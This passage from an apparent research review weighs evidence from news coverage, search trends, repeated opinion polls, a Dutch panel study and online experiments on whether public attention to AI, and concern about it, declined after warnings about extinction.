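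The software's list also included phrases about arrests, theft and weapons, which can appear in an article about AI without describing AI as dangerous. To check, two of the researchers each read 400 sentences that contained danger-related phrases. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from specific kinds of misuse, such as fraud. The share of sentences with vague threats, where the article didn't say what AI might do, also roughly doubled.

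The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can do a wide range of human tasks as well as people can, stayed at about 1.9%. The number of these articles rose from 15 to 100, so a regular reader would have come across the idea much more often, but AI news as a whole grew just as fast. The steady share suggests that extinction had not become a leading topic, though it is only a rough guide because an article can discuss extinction without using the term.

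Monthly figures can show whether coverage rose or fell after particular warnings, which a comparison of two six-month periods can't. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, gathered 1,682 headlines about AI from ten European and American newspapers over the same twelve months. Every month from November 2022 onwards had more headlines than the month before, with 44 in November and 446 in May.

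The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google that May therefore both came while coverage in these newspapers was rising, and it kept rising afterwards. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that warnings quickly make journalists lose interest in the subject. The rise is also the opposite of what we would expect if fading interest had prompted the warnings.

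It is much weaker evidence that the warnings increased coverage. The number of headlines had been rising for four months before the letter, and it grew by an average of nearly 50% a month over the whole period. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 eight days before the letter. Growth after the warnings therefore needs to be compared with the growth already under way. Both studies end on 31 May 2023, a day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they can't show whether readers or editors lost interest later that year.

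### Coverage in 2024 and 2025

A third and smaller decline came in 2025. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, analysed 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage peaked in October 2024 and again in January 2025, both times around major developments in AI, and had gradually declined by the middle of the year.

Software that rates tone classed 18.3% of the headlines as positive, 5.1% as negative and the rest as neutral. Two of the five main topics were AI stocks and forecasts of market growth. Although the forecast "AI 2027" came out that April, so few headlines were negative that the decline is hard to attribute to fatigue with warnings.

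Tone is an imperfect way to count warnings, since software could easily classify a factual headline about a scientist's fears as neutral. The decline also lasted only a few months at the end of a one-year sample, so it might have been a summer lull or a pause between product launches.

### Does the press hype AI or spread alarm?

Critics accuse journalists of both promoting AI and frightening people about it. The research seems to support both accusations. Fast and Horvitz found mostly optimistic coverage, and *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* reports an "optimistic bias". Ryazanov and colleagues describe a shift towards alarm. Vicsek and colleagues found mild disappointment rather than hype or alarm.

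These findings disagree less than they appear to, partly because the researchers studied different years. Vicsek and colleagues coded the quiet period just before ChatGPT, when there was less to be excited or frightened about. Ryazanov and colleagues measured a change, and coverage can become more alarmed while remaining hopeful overall. In the headlines that Sanguinetti and Palomo studied, the share with negative emotion rose by 59% after ChatGPT's release and the share with positive emotion fell by 26%, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

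The choice of newspaper also matters. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles but only 29% of the Washington Post's. Who was quoted made an even bigger difference. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. So a change in tone may come from a change in who is talking to reporters, even if journalists' own views stay the same.

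Sanguinetti and Palomo built an "AI anxiety index" to measure how far a headline presents AI as an alien force that acts on its own. They think classifying headlines as positive or negative is the wrong approach. The index combines nine features, some of which concern content, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether it performs a human action, and whether the headline mentions a threat such as an uprising. Others are typical of clickbait, including questions and words like "you". Headlines that named no particular person, place or organisation also scored higher.

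After ChatGPT's release, the index rose 10.6% overall, but it fell 6.8% in the five national newspapers and rose 61.4% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newspapers had less experience with the subject and reacted to a sudden craze.

But the regional figure probably exaggerates the change. Four of the five regional newspapers had increases of between 16% and 59%, all smaller than the group's, and the fifth, Ouest France, published few headlines about AI. A group average can rise faster than the averages of most of its members if the mix of newspapers changes. La Voz de Galicia, whose headlines were the least anxious of the ten newspapers, supplied many of the regional AI headlines before ChatGPT but only doubled its output afterwards, while the Manchester Evening News, whose headlines were the most anxious, increased its output 27-fold. The nine features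 are also not very consistent with one another. Their reliability score was 0.59, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

In both groups, the index began to decline in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, while the number of headlines kept rising until the end of May. If anxious headlines had been driving the boom, the index and the number of headlines would probably have moved together. However, the index doesn't count warnings, and a sober headline such as "Hinton leaves Google over AI risks" would score low on several of its features.

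The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, compares AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The newspapers presented AI's arrival as unavoidable and its outcome as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over what would happen, rather than simply promoting the technology. All three often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

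Magalhães still thinks the newspapers helped the industry, because readers who believe a technology is inevitable have little reason to oppose it. His argument resembles Vinsel's idea of criti-hype, except that the press spreads the companies' sense of inevitability rather than their claims of power. If he is right, the same article can both frighten readers and help promote AI. But his claim about whose interests the coverage served is a judgement, and the three newspapers' articles can't show how readers reacted.

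The evidence above is about tone, but the causal claim is only about warnings of extinction or loss of control. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how common these warnings are, using 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm or risk and sorted the harms into categories.

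About half of those 16,312 articles mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, or nearly 1,200 articles, which is less than 3% of the whole collection. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

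These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could read only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and the language model's labels often differed from those of the human coders. Even so, the true share would have to be several times higher for extinction to be a major part of AI news. This makes it less likely that people stopped following AI because they were tired of hearing about extinction. If they were tired of anything, it was probably AI in general. However, a small number of articles can have a large effect, especially if they run on front pages or spread on social media, and counting every article equally misses this.

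### What people searched for

Search records can show whether readers wanted to know more. The usual source is Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a phrase. Ryazanov and colleagues found that searches for AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, in much the same pattern as the number of articles.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used the tool to chart worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. They wanted to see whether warnings had made people curious about extinction. Interest grew unevenly from a very low base, with its main peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England that November had little effect.

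Trippenbach and colleagues then added two more phrases to the chart. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news reports of people who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, and the increase in August 2025 was so large that searches for "AI extinction" looked tiny beside it. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the same month. The researchers conclude that the public responds to harms close to daily life and largely ignores extinction. The results of a message test in the same paper are consistent with this.

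The chart can't support such a strong conclusion, because it shows relative search interest, not the number of searches. Google Trends calculates a phrase's share of all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. Every value therefore depends on what else is on the chart.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that weekly searches for "AI extinction" rise from 1,000 to 5,000 while total searches stay constant. If the phrase is charted alone, with the highest point set to 100, its line climbs from 20 to 100. If the chart also includes a phrase that reaches a million searches in its best week, the same fivefold increase appears as a rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the line looks flat.

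Measured search interest also depends on the phrase tracked. Someone who has just read about a warning may look up the scientist who gave it, or type "is AI dangerous". Few people would search for "AI extinction", and many would read the article and search for nothing. A low search volume for one phrase is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about the subject.

The timing of a peak is more reliable than its height, since rescaling changes only the height. The peak in May 2023 is good evidence that a warning can make people curious about the danger it describes. But the spike was brief, so it gives little support to the idea that warnings sustain interest in AI. Trippenbach and colleagues treat a smaller peak in August 2025 as a side effect of the news about suicides. They may be right, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month, and the chart doesn't show how much each event contributed.

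Search records also offer evidence on whether warnings about extinction take attention away from other problems with AI, as several critics said in 2023. They argued that if attention to AI is limited, time spent on a hypothetical catastrophe leaves less for biased algorithms or copyright. This assumes that warnings redistribute existing interest in AI rather than add to it.

An analysis of Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023 compared searches about existential risk with searches for current harms and for people and organisations that campaign about them. It adjusted for interest in AI as a whole, which could raise both. For most topics, the remaining relationship was too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk were one standard deviation higher (the typical size of the ups and downs in a series), searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations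 lower. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were 0.3 standard deviations higher.

A simple comparison over time supports the same conclusion. Searches for most of the campaigners and organisations were about as common after the warnings of spring 2023 as before, or more common. Searches about existential risk itself fell back after that spring.

None of this is strong evidence. The estimates are right only if nothing else affects interest in both existential risk and the other topics, which is unlikely because a politician's speech or a long television report could easily raise interest in several of them at once. But if warnings had drawn much attention away from current harms, signs of this should have appeared in more than one or two topics. The attention the warnings received didn't last, and it seems to have come mostly from outside the debate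 about AI's harms.

### Why timing alone can mislead

One can learn little from a fall in attention after a burst of warnings, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new AI model causes great excitement, and attention then falls by 20% every week only because the news gets old. Over five weeks, attention goes from 100 to 80, 64, 51 and 41. In the same weeks, people issue 5, 20, 30, 20 and 10 warnings.

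The warnings peak in the third week, in the middle of the fall in attention. By construction, they don't affect attention. The last two columns of the table show what would have happened if they had started to affect it after that peak.

| Week | Warnings | Attention, if warnings have no effect | Attention, if warnings speed up the fall to 30% a week | Attention, if warnings slow the fall to 10% a week |
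| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 20 | 51 | 45 | 58 |
| 5 | 10 | 41 | 31 | 52 |

In all three versions, attention is lower after the warnings than before them, even in the one where the warnings kept people interested. A fall after the warnings is therefore not enough to conclude that they caused it. Their effect is the difference between the actual fall and the 20% a week that would have happened anyway.

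Readers could also draw two opposite conclusions from the same ten numbers in the middle column, depending on where they start, and both would be wrong. From the first week to the third, warnings increase sixfold and attention drops by 36%, so warnings seem to drive people away. From the third week to the fifth, warnings drop by two-thirds and attention drops by another 36%, so interest seems to depend on warnings.

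Real data are harder to work with because nobody knows the normal rate of decline in advance. One could estimate it from the weeks before the warnings began, or from similar product launches that attracted few warnings, but either estimate could be wrong if another model came out halfway through. One also needs figures for short periods, because a six-week burst of warnings will not be visible in yearly counts like those of Fast and Horvitz or Vicsek and colleagues. The monthly counts by Sanguinetti and Palomo are more suitable, but they end while coverage was still rising.

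Even a perfect match with the 20% decline would only show that the warnings didn't affect attention. The decline might still have caused the warnings, since attention in the example was already falling when most of them appeared. If declines cause warnings, steeper declines should produce more of them, but very few seem to have followed the steepest decline in the newspaper record, which came after 1987.

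## What repeated surveys show about concern, awareness and use

Opinion polls measure concern and enthusiasm more directly than newspaper archives or search records do. But the wording of a question strongly affects the answers, so a poll is good evidence of change only if the pollster has asked the same question before.

In April 2026, Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults about a range of possible fears. About 52% were afraid that AI would harm the political process and about 50% that it would harm the economy, which put these fears third and seventh on the list. The Greek outlet Gazzetta reported the results under the headline *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("Artificial intelligence entered the 10 biggest fears for the first time"). But Chapman had never asked specifically about AI before, so the same fears might have ranked just as high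 in 2023.

### Concern and enthusiasm since 2021

The longest comparable series comes from Pew, which asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures up to 2025, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives those for 2026.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | Have heard or read a lot about AI |
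| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | – |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between two surveys. America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* dates the 38% figure to December 2022, and Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) dates the 52% figure to the week from 31 July to 6 August 2023. At the time of the first survey, ChatGPT had been out for a few weeks at most. By the second, GPT-4 had come out, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and the pause letter and the statement on extinction had been published. Either the warnings or the products could have caused the 14-point jump, and two surveys aren't enough to separate their effects.

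Concern has barely moved since August 2023. Even the two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 could easily be chance, because with samples of 5,023 and 3,488 people the margin of error on the difference is slightly more than two points. Those three years included "AI 2027", *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and two widely read resignation posts. None of them had a lasting effect on this measure, either by frightening more people or by wearing out existing concern.

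The question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, though. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The question also can't show whether people have stopped reading about AI, since they can lose interest in the news and still be worried.

The share of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI halved between 2021 and 2026, but most of that fall had happened by August 2023. It dropped from 15% to 10% between December 2022 and August 2023, while news coverage of AI was growing faster than ever and Americans were hearing much more about it. This timing is surprising if public feeling follows the hype cycle, because enthusiasm should then have risen during the boom and fallen afterwards.

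The trend in concern differs by age. Pew Research Center reports that concern among Americans aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years. Among those under 30 it has kept rising, and in June 2026, for the first time, a majority (55%) were more concerned than excited. Young adults have also heard the most about AI. In 2025, 62% said they had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over. This suggests that hearing about AI constantly does not make people stop worrying.

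However, under-30s' worry about AI may have little to do with extinction. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

Awareness, shown in the last column of the table, grew by about seven points a year. It is a poor measure of current attention because it rarely falls. Someone who had heard a lot about AI by 2024 will probably still say so in 2025, even after ignoring the subject for a year. But it shows that awareness and concern can move separately. From 2022 to 2023, awareness rose by 7 points and concern by 14. Over the next two years, awareness rose by another 14 points while concern fell by 2.

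These figures are for the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) describes a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which the median share of people more concerned than excited was 34%, compared with about half in the United States. The trend over time may also have been different in other countries.

### Whether people expect AI to do harm

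Two other pollsters ask whether AI does more harm than good, and both found that the share saying it does more harm rose in the past year. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The later poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier one had a similar margin, the margin on the change is a little under 5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

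Some of these people had probably been undecided a year earlier. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Up to seven points of the 11-point rise could therefore have come from people who had been undecided.

Gallup and Bentley University have asked their version of the question for longer, and their results look more like a cycle. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose for two years, then slipped from 31% to 27%.

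This is the best evidence in the polls that concern faded after the first wave of warnings. The decline fits the theory that people calm down once they get to know a technology. The recovery in concern in 2026 doesn't fit, because Americans had become more familiar with AI by then. The share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

Age groups also diverged during this fall. Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Because the national share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025 while the share among young adults rose, the share among adults 30 and over must have fallen by more than nine points. Any explanation based on fatigue or lost credibility would have to account for why only older adults reacted that way.

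Pew's series shows no such dip. Feeling uneasy about AI is different from judging that it does more harm than good, so older Americans may have remained uneasy while deciding that the damage was smaller than they had feared. But nobody has shown that this happened, and a fall that appears in only one of the two series supports only tentative conclusions.

The levels aren't comparable either. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that in 2026. Quinnipiac doesn't offer this answer, which is probably why its figure for harm is 16 points higher. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer when offered one.

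All three pollsters also found that more people now expect AI to destroy jobs.

| Pollster | Earlier share expecting fewer jobs | Share in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | 56% (2025) | 70% |
| Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Pew | 64% (2024) | 71% |

People worry less about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

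Growing fear of unemployment could explain much of the recent rise in concern, even if warnings about extinction had no effect. By the spring of 2026, technology leaders were themselves predicting job losses, and those warnings may have influenced opinion.

### Use, knowledge and concern

AI use shows no sign of falling. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who had used it to create images rose from 16% to 24%. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Trust didn't rise with use. Only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, a share Quinnipiac describes as largely unchanged.

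National figures can't show whether the same people are using AI more and worrying more. The totals would look the same if new users were fairly happy with AI while people who avoid it became angrier.

Surveys differ on whether people more familiar with AI are more worried about it. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more likely to be at least somewhat excited (44% compared with 12%), so people who feel well informed seem to have stronger feelings of both kinds. But in Chapman's survey, Gazzetta reports, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

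Both results could be right, because knowing about AI is different from using it. But people who were relaxed about AI from the start may be more willing to use it, so neither result can show that familiarity changes anyone's mind.

### How many people link AI with extinction

The longest-running survey question about human extinction comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of the subject. It asks people to name the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next hundred years, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers show whether people think of it without prompting.

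Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of respondents naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in summer 2026. Each time, the Observatory surveyed about 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Chance can noticeably affect results from samples this small. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the latest result, that is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 5.4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 29% and 39%. The margin for the 24% result is about 4.8 points. The margin for the difference between the two results is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, or about 7.2 points.

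| Interval | Change | Margin of error on the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 to April 2023 | +5 points | ±4.7 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | +3 points | ±5.5 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | +9 points | ±6.3 |
| December 2025 to summer 2026 | +10 points | ±7.2 |

The latest rise is therefore larger than chance would normally produce, though its true size could be as small as three points. Sampling error almost certainly does not explain the rise over the whole period.

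The Observatory also claims that the share is growing faster, but the evidence for that is much weaker, and the Observatory calls the conclusion somewhat speculative. The share grew by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025. If the last survey came eight months later, the share then grew by about 15 points a year. The difference of about 10 points a year has a margin of error of about 13, so the true rate may not have changed.

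The calculations also assume random samples, but these samples weren't random. People who do paid online surveys may follow technology more closely than most Americans. If that bias stayed the same, the level would be too high but the trend would still be informative. The Observatory adds that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, and that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself. Someone who names AI third on a list also doesn't necessarily believe that extinction is likely.

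Awareness rose least between April 2023 and April 2024, by an amount within the margin of error, even though that year included Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement, which received far more publicity than most warnings before it. Awareness may have jumped in the summer of 2023 and fallen back before the next survey, as searches about extinction did. The Observatory suggests that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI, the incidents of summer 2026 and the media attention they received. That would be a common cause, but five surveys in nearly four years are too few to establish it.

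Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60%, and that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. They compared polls by different organisations, including a British government survey from 2023 and their own from 2025, so they could have missed small changes. But the two findings are compatible. Most people may have been willing to say that loss of control worried them when a pollster mentioned it, while the number who thought of it unprompted grew from a low level.

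### Concern in autumn 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Boston 25 News reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stayed under human control.

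A week earlier, CBS News and YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and it could lead to medical and scientific discoveries. Quinnipiac University's September poll also found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI itself, although 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

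Fewer people think extinction is a high risk. The share was 33% in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The gap between this and Quinnipiac's 73% probably comes mostly from wording, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. The 33% also doesn't confirm the Observatory's 34%, because the October poll asked people to rate a risk, while the Observatory counted people who thought of it unprompted.

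Worry also varied by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

The September polls all came within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation post. They are good evidence that the public was not indifferent at the height of a wave of warnings. Pollsters would need to repeat the same questions in a quieter month to show how much of the worry the warnings had caused and how much of it would last.

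### How AI ranks against other problems

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that AI had low salience, ranking below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, who drew on the survey, note that earlier surveys had also found low salience, so years of heavy news coverage seem to have done little to raise it.

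Gallup's monthly polls are better for following changes. Gallup asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and sorts the answers into categories. The results for January to July 2026 have no category for AI (Gallup, 2026). The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which reached 1% in April and rounded to zero in the other six months. In July, by comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. All of these polls came before the warnings of September 2026.

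These figures may understate how much people care about AI. Gallup could reasonably count "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment and "the government won't control AI" under poor leadership. But only 1% of respondents named unemployment in July, so few people can have given the first answer. With 1,200 respondents and a margin of error of up to four points, the poll is also too small to detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, though it would have detected a rise that made AI as common an answer as immigration.

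Unlike pollution in the early 1970s, AI wasn't near the top of Americans' list of the country's main problems in any of these polls, so its salience can't have fallen far during those months. In Downs's terms, many Americans appear alarmed about AI without having reached the stage at which they treat it as one of those problems.

AI became a more practical issue for voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Some winning candidates, such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, had made data centres central to their campaigns.

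Opposition to data centres doesn't seem to depend much on fear of extinction. In March, Quinnipiac gave people who opposed a local data centre three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list didn't include dangerous AI, so the poll can't rule that reason out. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more opposed to data centres than those who thought it would help society. A general dislike of AI may strengthen local complaints, or a dispute over a data centre may make people dislike AI.

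### A Dutch study of news exposure and opinion

Most of these polls question different people each time and don't record what they have read. To find out whether news changes opinions, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly and compare those who saw more of a certain kind of coverage with those who saw less. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues did this in the Netherlands during ChatGPT's first year to learn whether a moral panic was beginning and whether the press was driving it (*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, 2025).

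The researchers recruited 2,216 adults from a commercial survey panel, chosen for a suitable mix of ages, sexes, education levels and regions. The first of five waves recorded which news outlets each person used and on how many days a week. The other four, in January–February, March–April, July–August and September–October 2023, asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT. People who had heard of it rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how large its effect on society would be and whether it would make society worse or better. After dropouts and the removal of careless respondents, 1,212 people remained in the second wave and 750 in the fifth.

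Dubèl and colleagues also collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published from January to October 2023 in the print and online editions of eleven Dutch news titles (17 outlets in all). Software translated each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT into English and classed it as positive, neutral or negative towards the product. An article's tone was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones, so it could range from −1 to 1. A human coder checked 100 sentences and agreed fairly well with the software (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

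The researchers then estimated how much ChatGPT coverage each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each wave. For every outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used it by the number of articles it had published about ChatGPT. They added up the results and took the natural logarithm, so that a few very heavy readers wouldn't dominate. To estimate exposure to positive or negative coverage, they also multiplied each outlet's figure by the average tone of its articles.

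Suppose someone reads one newspaper five days a week and another two days a week. The first published 20 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of −0.2, and the second published 10 with an average tone of 0.1. Multiplying each paper's article count by the days per week the person reads it gives a total of 5 × 20 + 2 × 10 = 120, whose natural logarithm is about 4.8. Multiplying by average tone as well gives a tone score of 5 × 20 × (−0.2) + 2 × 10 × 0.1 = −18, so this person's reading has been negative overall.

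News exposure helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. The share who had heard of it rose from 56% in the second wave to 73%, 84% and 88% in the next three. Among people who hadn't yet heard of it, those with high news exposure (one standard deviation above average) had a 54% chance of learning about it by the next wave, compared with 45% for those with low exposure. These estimates are adjusted for age, education and other differences.

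But exposure didn't change what people thought of ChatGPT. People who had probably read more negative coverage were no more likely to become pessimistic about its effect on society, and those who had read more coverage in strong terms were no more likely to expect a large effect. One standard deviation more exposure to negative news was associated with an estimated change of −0.01 standard deviations in people's ratings, with a standard error of 0.04. The effect of exposure, as measured, is therefore unlikely to have been larger than about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

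There was no sign of growing panic either. News attention to ChatGPT rose at first and then gradually declined, and the share of negative sentences in the coverage fell over the ten months. The public's average rating of ChatGPT's effect on society was 3.58 in the second wave and 3.59 in the fifth, slightly more pessimistic than the midpoint of 4.

It did dip to 3.32 in March and April, around the time of GPT-4 and the pause letter, before recovering by the summer. The dip could be a brief reaction to that news. It could also come from a change in who was answering, since many people had only just heard of ChatGPT and may have been more sceptical than those who found it early. Dubèl and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

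The study is useful evidence against the idea that ordinary press coverage steadily frightens readers, but it has serious limits as a test of existential-risk warnings. It covered one country, one product and ten months, and it measured the tone of sentences about ChatGPT. An article about Hinton's fears could count as neutral if it mentioned ChatGPT only in passing, and would be left out if it didn't mention ChatGPT at all.

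The exposure scores were also rough, because they were based on people's usual reading habits and not on the articles they had opened. Such errors tend to make a real effect look smaller. Dubèl and colleagues suggest tracking what people read as a better method.

A more basic problem is that the study compares light and heavy newspaper readers. If nearly everyone heard a warning from television, friends or social media, both groups would have changed their minds by about the same amount, and the study would have found no effect of exposure. The researchers adjusted for how much television news and social media people used, but didn't analyse what those sources said about AI. They also asked people what they thought of ChatGPT, not whether they were tired of hearing about it, so the study can't show whether coverage made anyone lose interest.

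## Experiments and comparable evidence on frightening messages

In an experiment, researchers decide who reads a warning, so any differences afterwards can't be due to people's reading habits, as they could be in the Dutch survey. Several teams have tested warnings about AI, some with proper experiments. They mostly measured what people believed minutes later, which is weak evidence of whether those people stay interested. Research on health campaigns, climate change and tornado alerts goes back further, although the dangers are different.

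### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

The editors of the journal *Nature* are among the critics who say that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public risk assessment, quotes their June 2023 conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology would support the editors' complaint. The idea is that people can only worry so much, so a new threat leaves less worry for the others. *Credible Threat*, which compares how people see Covid-19 and climate change, also uses the term "worry budget". If the hypothesis holds for AI, someone who reads about extinction from AI should become less concerned about biased algorithms or lost jobs.

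Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had a control group that read nothing and three groups that each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate risks to society, and the third about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

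Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might be mixing up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third they asked all three questions.

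The table shows how much reading about extinction changed the average rating. An asterisk marks changes that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the correction, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
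| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

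On average, people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment they also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we'd expect if people had a finite pool of worry. Perhaps a story about one danger of AI makes its other dangers seem more plausible.

The last row is the exception. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small increase. The unweighted average of the two is a drop of about 0.16 points, so the article's title slightly overstates its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future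 Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm was more likely, so reading five headlines didn't change that order. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

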